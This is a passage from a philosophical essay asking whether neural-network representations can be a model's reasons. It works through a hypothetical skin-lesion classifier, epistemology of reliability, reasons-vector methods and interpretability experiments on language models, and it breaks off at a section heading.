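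A lesion with an active border direction is still slightly more likely to be benign than malignant. *Nair on adding up reasons*, a blog post about the philosopher Shyam Nair's account of how reasons combine, discusses a similar case, in which someone learns that a coin is biased 60 to 40 towards heads. This raises the probability of heads, but she shouldn't believe on that basis that the coin will land heads. The post concludes that the bias is a reason to believe it in one sense and not in another. In the same way, the border can count in favour of "malignant" without being enough to justify that verdict, though it may be enough to justify a biopsy, which is a decision about what to do.

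Suppose the ruler direction has the same rates as the border direction in a clinic where doctors measure the moles that worry them. Its likelihood ratio is also 8, so the ruler is as good evidence as the border. But in a clinic where nurses put a ruler in every photograph, the ruler direction is active on all 1,000 lesions, so its activity doesn't help identify the malignant ones.

| Direction and clinic | Active on malignant lesions (of 100) | Active on benign lesions (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malignancy when active |
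|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, either clinic | 80 | 90 | 8 | 47% |
| Ruler, where doctors measure worrying moles | 80 | 90 | 8 | 47% |
| Ruler, where nurses measure every mole | 100 | 900 | 1 | 10% |

The harm depends on how much the model relies on the ruler. Suppose it treats the two directions as independent signs and prints "malignant" when the combined probability is above one half. In the first clinic, if the signs are independent among malignant lesions and among benign ones, both directions are active on 64 malignant lesions and 9 benign ones. The model calls these 73 lesions malignant, and 88% of them are. In the second clinic the ruler is always there, so the model prints "malignant" for all 170 lesions with an active border direction, and only 47% of them are. Its overall accuracy drops from 95.5% to 89%, slightly below that of a program that always prints "benign".

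Assuming independence can overstate the ruler's value as evidence. If doctors used a ruler because the border was irregular, the ruler would add little to what the border already indicated, and a model that counted both would count the same evidence twice.

The network itself is the same at both clinics. Rulers still cause the ruler direction to become active, its activity still shows that a ruler is present, and it still raises the score. Only the connection between rulers and cancer is gone. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* describes a well-known case of this sort that Dretske's theory deals with. Barney looks at a real barn in a county that also contains nine barn façades. His visual experience is the same as it would be anywhere else, but the probability that he is looking at a barn is only 1 in 10, so the experience doesn't carry the information that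 there is a barn in front of him.

Dretske also distinguishes real connections from coincidences. In an example that *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* takes up, all of Herman's children happen to have measles. Because this is a coincidence, the fact that Alice is one of his children doesn't carry the information that she has measles. The ruler in the first clinic is better evidence than that, because a worried doctor connects it to the mole. But this connection depends on a habit, and a manager could end it. Irregular borders are more robust evidence because their connection to melanoma depends on how tumours grow. They would still be weaker evidence in a clinic that saw only patients referred by other doctors for irregular borders, because many benign lesions there would have them too, and the ratio would be well below 8. Even with the same ratio, the probability of cancer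 depends on how common it is. If only 1 lesion in 100 were malignant, an active border direction would raise the probability to about 7%.

The ruler example also shows that the second condition is ambiguous. If a representation must make malignancy more probable *wherever the model is used*, then the ruler is the model's reason in the first clinic but not in the second, even though the model does the same thing in both. It seems better to require that the representation made malignancy more probable in the training cases. The ruler can then be a motivating reason in both clinics but a normative reason only in the first, which means that a model, like a person, can have bad reasons.

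### How a state can be wrong

A model can also be wrong about the border itself. Suppose a dark hair lies across a smooth mole and the border direction becomes active. We would like to say the model has mistaken the hair for an irregular edge, but this is impossible on Dretske's strict definition, which requires a signal that carries the information that the border is irregular to make this certain. If hairs also produce the signal, it never carried that information. The relaxed definition allows the direction to be active when the border is smooth, but it doesn't explain why this is an error, since the activity makes "an irregular border or a hair" at least as probable as an irregular border.

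This is Fodor's problem about the dog and the horse again, and the usual answer appeals to functions. The function of a representation in a trained network presumably depends on why training gave it influence over the output. If hairs were equally common on malignant and benign moles in the training photographs, responding to irregular borders helped the model get the labels right, but responding to hairs didn't. So there is a good case for treating the response to the hair as a malfunction. The case is weaker if hairs were rarer on malignant moles or if nobody recorded where the hairs were.

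The appeal to training has another problem, because the engineers rewarded correct verdicts, which leaves open what the border direction has the function of indicating. One could argue that it indicates malignancy by way of borders, or that it indicates something that has no name. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the second possibility with StopSignDetector, an imagined program that blinks a red light when a car's camera picks up a stop sign. They say we know from its training only that it reacts to some structural property, S, that most of the photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, in which case they must be reacting to different properties. Engineers can also make a good classifier fail by adding a few bits of tape to a sign, or a layer of pixels too faint for people to see. Cappelen and Dever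 point out that calling this a misclassification assumes the program was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, it may have made no mistake.

The same problems count against Alfred's view that an output can be good evidence without meaning anything. Cappelen and Dever suspect that explaining why a detector should stay reliable in new cases would come close to giving a theory of content anyway.

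Cappelen and Dever's own approach can explain errors by appealing to history. Jones's visual experience represents a snake, not just a thin striped shape, because his ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes. Cappelen and Dever want such explanations not to depend on features that only humans or animals have, such as an evolutionary past. This seems feasible for the lesion model's output. Doctors supplied the labels, engineers built the program to find cancer, and clinics use it for that purpose, so it is wrong if it prints "malignant" for a harmless mole.

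It is much less clear that this works for the border direction, since nobody labelled borders and no clinic uses the direction for anything. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that their account, if it succeeds, shows how a credit-scoring program can say that Lucie is high risk and reveals nothing of the reasoning that might have produced this output. But the third condition requires content for the intermediate states, which would have to be the model's reasons. Researchers could narrow down the candidate contents by showing the model images of smooth moles with hairs, jagged coins and so on, and checking which ones affect the verdict through the border direction. They might still have to choose between several descriptions that fit equally well.

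### The clairvoyant and the thermometer

Even if the question of content has an answer, it isn't obvious that reliable connections to the world are enough to make a representation a reason. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters but has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. His belief is true and comes from his power, but he has no evidence for it. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to believe it. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) lists this "clairvoyance problem" among the three most important problems for Goldman, because it suggests that a reliable process isn't sufficient for justification.

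Keith Lehrer's example is closer to the case of a machine. Without Mr Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in his head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself thinking that the temperature is 104 degrees, accepts this without wondering why, and is right. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't *know* the temperature, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about it are accurate.

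Reliabilists have replied in several ways. Goldman's 1979 theory already included the condition that a belief isn't justified if the believer could also have used another reliable process that would have led her not to hold it. Goldman later applied a similar idea to Norman, who could have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have come across some sign of it by now. This reply is plausible for an ordinary adult but less helpful for someone who couldn't reason that way.

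In the 1990s Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing the process that produced it with a mental list of good and bad processes. Sight and memory are on the list as good, and clairvoyance as bad. This may well explain why Norman's belief strikes people as unjustified, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Jack Lyons proposed that a belief without further support is justified only if it comes from an ability that developed from the believer's learning and inborn constitution. Truetemp's belief clearly fails this test because it comes from an implant. Norman's might pass, depending on where his clairvoyance came from. Some reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified.

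The lesion model passes Goldman's test, but only because it is too limited to have another process with which it could have checked its verdict. It does better on Lyons's test if training counts as the model's own learning, since its sensitivity to borders came from training.

But the lesion model is more like the thermometer in Truetemp's head than like Truetemp or Norman. We think Truetemp should have wondered where his thoughts came from. Nobody would make that complaint about the thermometer, but nobody would say that it has reasons either. Reliabilists don't have to say so, because their theory is about when beliefs are justified, and they can allow that some beliefs are justified even though the believer has no reason for them. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, who has a brain lesion that causes groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs,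 but it isn't her reason for them. Making her brain lesion reliable would turn her into something like Norman, and it would be odd if that alone gave her a reason.

The lesion model differs from Norman in one respect that helps the causal-evidential account. In BonJour's story, nothing that Norman is aware of or represents stands between the President's being in New York and Norman's belief that he is there. The lesion model has an intermediate state about the mole's border, and the border bears on whether the mole is malignant. But a thermostat has an intermediate state too. Its metal strip bends as the room gets warmer, so the bend is good evidence of the temperature, and when the strip bends far enough it switches off the boiler. Few people would call the warmth of the room the thermostat's *reason* for switching off the boiler.

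Dretske offered a way to draw this distinction in a later book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988). The strip controls the boiler because an engineer saw that it indicated the temperature and wired it up for that purpose, so what it indicates explains what the engineer did. In an animal that learns, what an internal state indicates can explain why that state controls the animal's behaviour. When a bird eats a foul-tasting butterfly and afterwards avoids that kind, a state that indicates such butterflies has gained control over what the bird does because of what it indicates. Dretske held that this is how a state's content can help to explain behaviour.

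In this respect, training makes the lesion model more like the bird. No engineer chose the border direction or connected it to the verdict. It came to affect the verdict because its activity correlated with malignancy in the training photographs. But people chose the labels, and a wrong verdict does not harm the model the way a foul butterfly sickens the bird. Adding Dretske's requirement as a fifth condition would exclude the thermostat but not the border or the ruler. It would also give the account a principled way to distinguish a reason from any other reliable cause. McDowell would say that the bird responds to a reason without responding to it *as* one, and Dretske's requirement does not address that objection.

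Rabinowitz's second difficulty, the generality problem, also affects the lesion model. The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, and only some of the descriptions pick out a reliable process. We can describe the lesion model as classifying photographs of moles, or as classifying photographs from clinics where doctors measure only the moles that worry them. In the invented figures, 88% of the lesions it called malignant in one clinic were malignant, compared with 47% in the other, so whether its process is reliable depends on which cases one includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the actual one. A patient in the second clinic has more reason to care about local reliability.

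### A vector of reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb propose a way to measure how strongly a particular neuron supports a particular conclusion, which nothing discussed so far provides. Their method is based on Leitgeb's mathematical theory of reasons for belief. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb (2026) treats reasons as facts that support a belief with a certain numerical strength, and he intends the theory as a logic of *normative* reasons.

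The theory begins with a finite set of "possible worlds". When Hornischer and Leitgeb apply it to an image classifier, each world is an image together with its correct label. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "The image shows a 3" is the set of all images with the label 3. A belief assigns a probability to each world. A reason is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each world. The entry xₖ is how strongly the reason supports world k being the actual one. Someone who starts with belief b and takes account of reason x should multiply the probability of each world k by e to the power xₖ, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

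The strength with which x speaks for a proposition A is

D = ½ log (new odds of A ÷ old odds of A).

If the reason makes no difference to the odds, D is 0, and if it lowers them, D is negative. The factor of ½ sets the scale. Hornischer and Leitgeb define the elementary reason for A as the vector with 1 for every world in A and −1 for every other world. It multiplies the odds by e², so its strength is 1. To combine two reasons, one adds their vectors. Leitgeb's axioms leave only the scale open.

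To apply this to a neuron, researchers run the network on every image in the set and record the neuron's activation for each one. The resulting list is the neuron's reasons vector. Researchers don't have to train a second network, as they would with sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding the features a model represents.

For example, suppose a neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on two photographs of malignant moles, and 1 and 0 on two photographs of benign ones. Its reasons vector is then (2, 1, 1, 0). If all four photographs start out equally probable, the old odds of malignancy are 1 to 1. The vector gives the photographs weights of e² = 7.39, e = 2.72, e = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. The malignant ones have a total weight of 10.11 and the benign ones 3.72, so the new odds are 2.72 to 1 and the probability of malignancy is 73%. The strength is ½ log 2.72 = 0.5. By the same formula, a strength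 of 2.36, like that of the neuron for the digit 3, means the odds rise by a factor of about 112. If one image in ten shows a 3, that would raise the probability from 10% to 93%.

The strength of a sum of vectors generally isn't the sum of their strengths. Suppose a second neuron, with the vector (2, 1, 0, 1), also supports malignancy with strength 0.5. The two vectors add up to (4, 2, 1, 1), which has strength 1.22 rather than 1, because both neurons are most active on the same malignant mole but differ in which benign mole they are more active on. Adding vectors takes this into account, which is an advantage over adding scores. It is a further question whether adding vectors is always right. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* argues that an additive model of what one ought to do can handle cases where either of two factors is sufficient or cases where both are necessary, but not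 both kinds. Keeling's argument is about reasons for action, however, and Leitgeb says that his own theory avoids the problems critics have found with adding reasons.

The method can be compared with the likelihood calculation for the 1,000 lesions. If every lesion starts out equally probable, the strength is ½ log(M/B), where M is the average of e^activation over malignant lesions and B is the same average over benign ones. Suppose the border direction has an activation of 5 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. Its strength is then 1.01, close to the 1.04 (½ log 8) expected from its likelihood ratio. If its active value is 1 instead of 5, its strength is 0.35, although it is active on the same lesions. In many networks, engineers could multiply a neuron's activations by five and divide its outgoing weights by five without changing any output. The strengths therefore depend partly on how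 a network happens to scale its activations, so it is risky to read them as measures of how much evidence a neuron provides.

### What the experiments found

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tested the method on LeNet, a classic image classifier design, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 test images as worlds. Neurons in the early layers had fairly low strengths for any digit, while those in later layers had larger strengths, positive or negative. Each output neuron strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others. When they trained three copies from different random starting points, different neurons in the middle of the network came to support a 3, so the design alone doesn't determine a neuron's role.

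They then tested faithfulness by intervening on the 128-neuron layer just before the output. For images of a given digit, they chose the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and set each to m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation and a its current one. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving the right answer. In a harder test, they tried to make the network output a digit that wasn't in the image. They chose the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit and set each to m − 5a. This produced the target digit about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9.

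Pushing a sixth of a layer's neurons far from their normal values can easily break a classifier. For example, a neuron with an average of 1 and a current activation of −2 would jump to 7 in the first test. Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with 20 neurons chosen at random, so we can't tell how much of the 100% is due to choosing the right neurons. The 60% is more impressive, because random damage would be unlikely to produce one particular digit so often.

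They ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using sentences from film reviews. The model passes a list of 896 numbers from layer to layer, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. Before any intervention, the model correctly classified 91.2% of the sentences as positive or negative. Changing ten positions in the last layer turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones, and a corresponding change turned 98.6% of its correct "negative" answers into "positive" ones. This is good evidence that the method finds positions that affect the answer. But the last layer comes just before the output, so those positions may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than anything in the review that supports it.

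Hornischer and Leitgeb also asked whether the network's reasons are *correct*, meaning that their structure matches the structure of the data. They compared the activations that different images produce and found that images of the same digit form clear clusters in the last layer before the output, but mostly not in the first layer. This is a weak test of whether the reasons are good. Only one simple step remains after that last layer, so the network could hardly be 99% accurate unless it had already separated the digits. A lesion model that relied entirely on rulers could produce equally clear clusters of malignant and benign moles for images from the clinic where it was trained.

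Finally, they trained networks to have stronger reasons by adding a penalty that is larger when an output neuron gives weak support to its own digit. Accuracy hardly changed (99.12% with the penalty and 99.11% without). Success rates in the harder intervention test rose to between 60% and 80% for all digits, while six had been below 60% without the penalty. The network was also harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the images. At one level of change, it classified 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network. At a higher level, it classified 44.6% correctly, compared with 27.1%.

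A different penalty rewards a neuron for resembling the elementary reason for its digit. It raised success in the harder test to well above 90% for every digit except 2 and made the clusters clearer, but it did not make the network harder to fool. So a network can have what the method counts as better reasons without being more robust. Neither penalty would have helped with the ruler, because both reward an output neuron for agreeing with the training labels, and in the first clinic the ruler matches the labels as well as the border does.

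### The model's reason or the observer's evidence?

The calculation of a reasons vector fits an observer better than it fits the network. It is still natural to read the vector as a description of what the network takes into account, and Hornischer and Leitgeb speak of a model performing well "for the right reasons". An observer who has the labelled images, assigns probabilities to them and learns about a neuron's activations can use the vector to update her beliefs. The network has no such probabilities. It processes one image at a time and never compares its activation on this image with its activations on a thousand others, so the vector is a column in the researchers' table rather than a state of the network.

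The strengths also change when the researchers choose a different set of images, even though the network stays the same. With photographs from the first clinic, the ruler direction supports malignancy exactly as strongly as the border direction. With photographs from the second, the ruler direction's strength is 0 because it has the same activation on every lesion. The calculation also doesn't require a neuron to affect the output, so only the interventions show that the network uses it. If engineers cut every connection leading out of the border neuron, its reasons vector would stay the same, and an observer who read its activation would still have good evidence about the mole.

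On a more favourable reading, a reasons vector might help to show what a neuron stands for, while the neuron's activation on a given photograph affects the verdict on that mole. Similarly, we find out what a person means by "irregular" by seeing which outlines she applies the word to, although the list of those outlines isn't in her head when she uses it. On this reading, the method supplies the evidential part of the causal-evidential link and the interventions supply the causal part. That comes close to what the account requires, but it leaves out the question of content. The vector (2, 1, 1, 0) records support for "malignant", and it would be the same whether the neuron responded to borders, rulers or hairs.

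Leitgeb's theory doesn't settle whose reasons these are, because it is about facts that count in favour of a belief. A neuron's high activation is such a fact, and so is the irregular border. A dermatologist who knew either fact could take it as a reason to suspect melanoma. But according to Hornischer and Leitgeb, *having* a reason is a propositional attitude, like belief. They show that a network contains states that an informed observer could treat as reasons, and that changing those states changes the network's output. To conclude that the network has the reasons, one would also need to hold either that such an attitude is just a state with the right causes, history and effects, or that a network has attitudes of some other kind.

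## Do the representations that networks learn have conceptual structure?

A conceptualist may accept that the lesion model's border direction tracks irregular borders and helps to produce the verdict. She will still ask whether the network can use that direction for anything else, as a dermatologist can with her concept of an irregular border. Researchers now have some evidence, mostly from language models, about whether networks have anything closer to concepts.

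### Four tests

The best-known mark of conceptual structure is recombination, which Evans's generality constraint describes. Someone who meets the constraint and has concepts of 50 objects and 20 properties can think 1,000 simple thoughts, because she can combine any object with any property. A system that learned each thought separately would need 1,000 representations, and having 999 of them would not give it the last one. Researchers can test a network for recombination by replacing one part of what it represents and checking whether the output changes to fit the new combination.

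Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack representations built from recombinable parts. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) holds that the conflict they saw between neural networks and systematic thought is only apparent. It also identifies a harder challenge, that of making a whole body of thought coherent, which it says neural networks still don't meet. The experiments below bear only on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

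A second test is whether the network reuses the same representation across different tasks, languages or formats, and whether the representation affects the output in each. A third is whether the representation can serve as a step in an inference, so that changing the step changes the conclusion to match. Nicholas Shea's work suggests a fourth test, which is about how a network gets from one representation to the next.

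### Shea on two kinds of computation

Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a computational step faithful to content if its output is guaranteed, or at least likely, to be true when its inputs are true. The step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents involved. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific, because the step relies on the fact that dogs bark and doesn't help predict what parrots do. Inferring "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" is non-content-specific, since the same procedure works for robins.

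Shea's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Training gives a basic deep network a large set of input–output dispositions. For example, some images lead to the label "train" and others to "cherry".
2. Each disposition is reliable only because the images that trigger it tend to show trains, or cherries. How the network should label trains is no guide to how it should label cherries.
3. So the steps in such a network are mostly content-specific.
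4. A system restricted to steps of this kind needs a great deal of training data and may lose old dispositions when it learns new ones. It also copes badly when the right response depends on a long series of past events.
5. Some newer systems avoid these problems by storing past episodes in a separate memory and applying one procedure to whatever they retrieve. That procedure is non-content-specific.
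6. Human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and link them.
7. So a network needs both kinds to come close to human conceptual thought.

The long series in line 4 are a problem because there are so many possible ones. If any of ten things can happen at each of six moments, there are a million possible series, and a system that relies on dispositions must already be disposed to respond to each of them.

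Shea classes the layer-to-layer steps of an image classifier as content-specific. He cites an analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven, which suggests that such a network turns edges and blobs into contours and textures, and then into parts of objects. Different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes. Shea points out that convolution can treat one pattern of edges quite differently from another, even though it applies the same weights to every region of an image and so may look like a general procedure.

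On the other side, Shea puts the calculation that some game-playing systems use to compare a new situation with every stored one, because it works the same way whatever the situations are. He also includes the search through possible moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, fall somewhere in between. Shea mentions evidence that some of their parts perform relatively general operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence or tracking which expressions refer to the same thing. He regards it as an empirical question which kind each step in a trained network is.

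The answer depends on the level of description. Every neuron multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, so all networks are uniform at the level of individual neurons. Shea's claim is about patterns of activation across a layer, because he thinks a network represents trains and cherries in those patterns.

On Shea's definition, the lesion model's step from the border direction to "malignant" is content-specific, because it relies on the link between irregular borders and melanoma. An experienced dermatologist may take the same kind of step when she glances at a mole, but she can also use her concept of an irregular border in a general argument. For example, she can reason that if all the moles on a list have irregular borders and this mole is on the list, then this mole has an irregular border. So a single content-specific step doesn't show that a representation isn't a concept. We also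 have to check whether the representation can be used in other steps.

### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned during training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If p is high for irregular borders and low for smooth ones in new photographs, the researchers have decoded border irregularity from the activations.

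*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses probes to study questions like "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" The researchers train the probes on one-step questions, using the activations at the end of the subject's name to predict the beginning of the answer. They then apply the probes to the two-step question to see whether its activations reveal the spouse, whom the question doesn't name. If they do, that is some evidence that the model represents him similarly in both kinds of question. But a probe can sometimes make part of the inference itself. If it had learned whom Hailey Bieber married, it could output her husband's name from activations that represented only her.

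Probes find only the properties that researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search more widely. They are useful because single neurons in a language model typically respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more properties than it has neurons. An autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from it:

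f = max(0, Ah + a), ĥ = Df + d.

Training adjusts the tables A and D and the constants a and d to make |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ small. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label each entry, for example as "Texas", by looking at the inputs that make it large. They usually call the entries "features", but "unit" is less ambiguous.

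Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the search for such variables with the discovery of subatomic particles, since researchers have to posit both to explain what they observe. The comparison is a little too favorable to autoencoders, because researchers decide how many units to allow, and allowing more often splits one unit into several narrower ones. The number of parts they find depends partly on their own choices.

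Decoding a feature from a network doesn't show that the network *uses* it. Suppose a tiny network has two activations, b for the border and r for the ruler, and its score for malignancy is 0 × b + 3 × r. A probe can read the border perfectly from b, even though changing b would never change the score. A probe can also succeed when the network doesn't represent the border at all. If rulers appear beside 90% of irregular moles and 10% of smooth ones, a probe that reads only r will be right about the border 90% of the time.

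*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the same distinction with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone using the map to find a street doesn't rely on that information. Yetman measures information as the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). If half the moles in the ruler example are irregular, the ruler carries about 0.53 bits of information about the border, out of a possible 1. Yetman proposes that a system represents a feature if it has a state that carries information about the feature and meets three further conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour.

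To test for a causal part, researchers have to intervene. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a procedure for multi-step questions that takes three runs. In the first, the model answers normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the representation of the question's subject. In the third, they repeat the normal run but replace one activation with its value from the noisy run. The effect of the activation at position i in layer l is

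IE(i, l) = P(clean) − P(patched),

where each P is the probability of the correct answer. If this probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. The result shows that the activation matters, but not what it represents, because noise could disrupt many things at once. An interchange intervention is more informative. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) explains that it requires a second prompt that differs subtly from the first. Researchers transfer an activation from one run to the other and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

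### Guarini's moral cases

In a 2013 article in *Topoi*, Guarini tried to read reasons from the hidden units (the neurons between input and output) of a very small network, the Moral Case Classifier. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 1 output unit, and 24 context units that hold a copy of the previous hidden activations. Guarini gives it each case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then a motive or a consequence. The only actions are killing and allowing to die. The target output is 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones.

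Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The hidden activations for each case specify a point in a 24-dimensional space. He plotted all 326 cases as cones whose position, size, tilt and colours showed their values on the 14 dimensions in which they vary most. The first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most, neatly separates the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. He had given the network no information about which cases were alike. One case of killing to escape an imposed burden lay on the impermissible side but was closer, by one measure of distance, to the permissible cases. He suggests that this could explain how people can treat two cases as similar while judging them differently.

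Guarini interprets the space using contributory standards. Read as a contributory standard, "Killing is wrong" means that killing always counts against an action, though how strongly it counts can vary from case to case, and other considerations, such as self-defence, can outweigh it. He disagrees with Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that people can learn right from wrong without any such standards. On Guarini's interpretation, the network has implicit reasons, though it can't state them to itself or to anyone else.

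A contributory standard also suits the lesion model. "An irregular border counts towards malignancy" would describe it well if the border direction raised the score in every photograph, by any amount. But Guarini's plot is weaker evidence of reasons than it looks. The single output unit takes its input directly from the hidden units, so a network that classifies the cases correctly has to separate them in the hidden units, just as the digit classifier that Hornischer and Leitgeb tested had to separate its digits before the last step. To show that the network treats killing as a consideration in its own right, one would need to change its representation of killing without changing the rest of the case.

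In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra study a more recent network of this kind. Their two-layer transformer agrees with 77% of the judgements in data from Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trace biases in its decisions to distinct stages of its processing. This helps explain where a bias comes from, but it doesn't show that the processing at that stage is built from reusable parts.

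### From Dallas to Austin

Better evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

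They traced the model's processing with a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a more interpretable approximation, here one with 30 million units. Researchers can then graph which units influenced each other and the output for a particular prompt. In this graph, units for Dallas led to units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

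The graph describes the approximation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the units that prompt it to say a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" units hardly changed the Texas units. The state and the request for a capital are therefore separable parts of the process.

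They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which units represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this if the model looks up the capital of whatever state its activations represent, but it is hard to explain if the model had merely memorised the original sentence. Units for places other than US states could also change the answer, but in some cases the researchers had to activate them more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these units fit less naturally into the mechanism. The model's ability to combine "capital" with a place may therefore be less general than a person's.

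*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that takes both images and text. Shown a Canadian flag and asked to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When the researchers edited components of the model's activations related to the country, without changing the image or the question, the answer became "Athens, Attica". The edit changed both the capital and the region, and the two still matched, as they would if the model had worked out both from the country.

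In these cases a representation plays an intermediate role that looks like a premise's. The result of Shea's test is less clear. Going from Texas to Austin works only because Austin is the capital of Texas, and it doesn't help with California. A person who answers the question may also rely on a memorised fact, but she can usually state it, question it and use it as a premise. As far as the graph shows, the model has the fact only as a disposition to go from one set of units to another. The way the model combines the pieces seems more general, since the same "capital" units work with different states.

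### The opposite of "small" in three languages

To test reuse and recombination together, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the processing had three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to, and the language of the answer. They then changed one part at a time.

When they replaced the antonym units in all three languages with synonym units taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the units for smallness with units for heat, also taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each original prompt. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. These swaps are close to the ones the generality constraint requires.

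The synonym substitution required activations six times as strong as natural ones, although it began to work at about four times in each language. Interventions this strong might create combinations of activations that the model doesn't produce by itself. But the outputs were sensible and in the right language, which is reassuring because random damage would rarely have that effect.

Of the 27 units that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 (74%) were active for all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three graphs after they removed the less influential units. The second figure is more relevant to whether representations can be reasons, since an active unit may have little effect on what the model does. The units shared across languages also tended to have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English is to some extent the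 model's default language.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how much Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations are shared between languages, using paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of texts, it divided the number of units active in both by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. There was little overlap between languages in the first and last layers, and more in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. Larger models may therefore share more of their representations between languages, but a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend.

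### An addition table that works on citations

Arithmetic gives a clearer case of a model using one representation in different formats. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes its last digit, 5. The second pathway relies on what is in effect an entry in a memorised addition table, a unit that responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

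Lindsey and colleagues found the same unit active in texts that contain no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6. The previous measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. The unit was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model uses the unit in citations as well as in sums.

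Whether this is a general procedure in Shea's sense depends on the kind of generality required. The unit works for minutes, years and plain numbers alike, so it doesn't depend on what the numbers are about, but it does depend on the digits. The entry for 6 and 9, which gives a final digit of 5, doesn't help the model add 7 and 8, which requires another entry. A step can therefore be widely reused and still be specific to its content. This doesn't make the model's arithmetic inhuman, since children who learn an addition table also memorise such entries.

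The model can also use a sum without outputting it. In a line of code that compares (4 + 5) × 3 with a missing number, it correctly supplies 27. The units for 4 + 5 favour the answer 9, but they also feed into the multiplication when other units indicate that the expression continues. The same result can therefore be an answer in one context and an intermediate step in another. This is stronger evidence that a representation plays a role in inference than a single chain like the one from Dallas to Austin.

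### Results that fit less well

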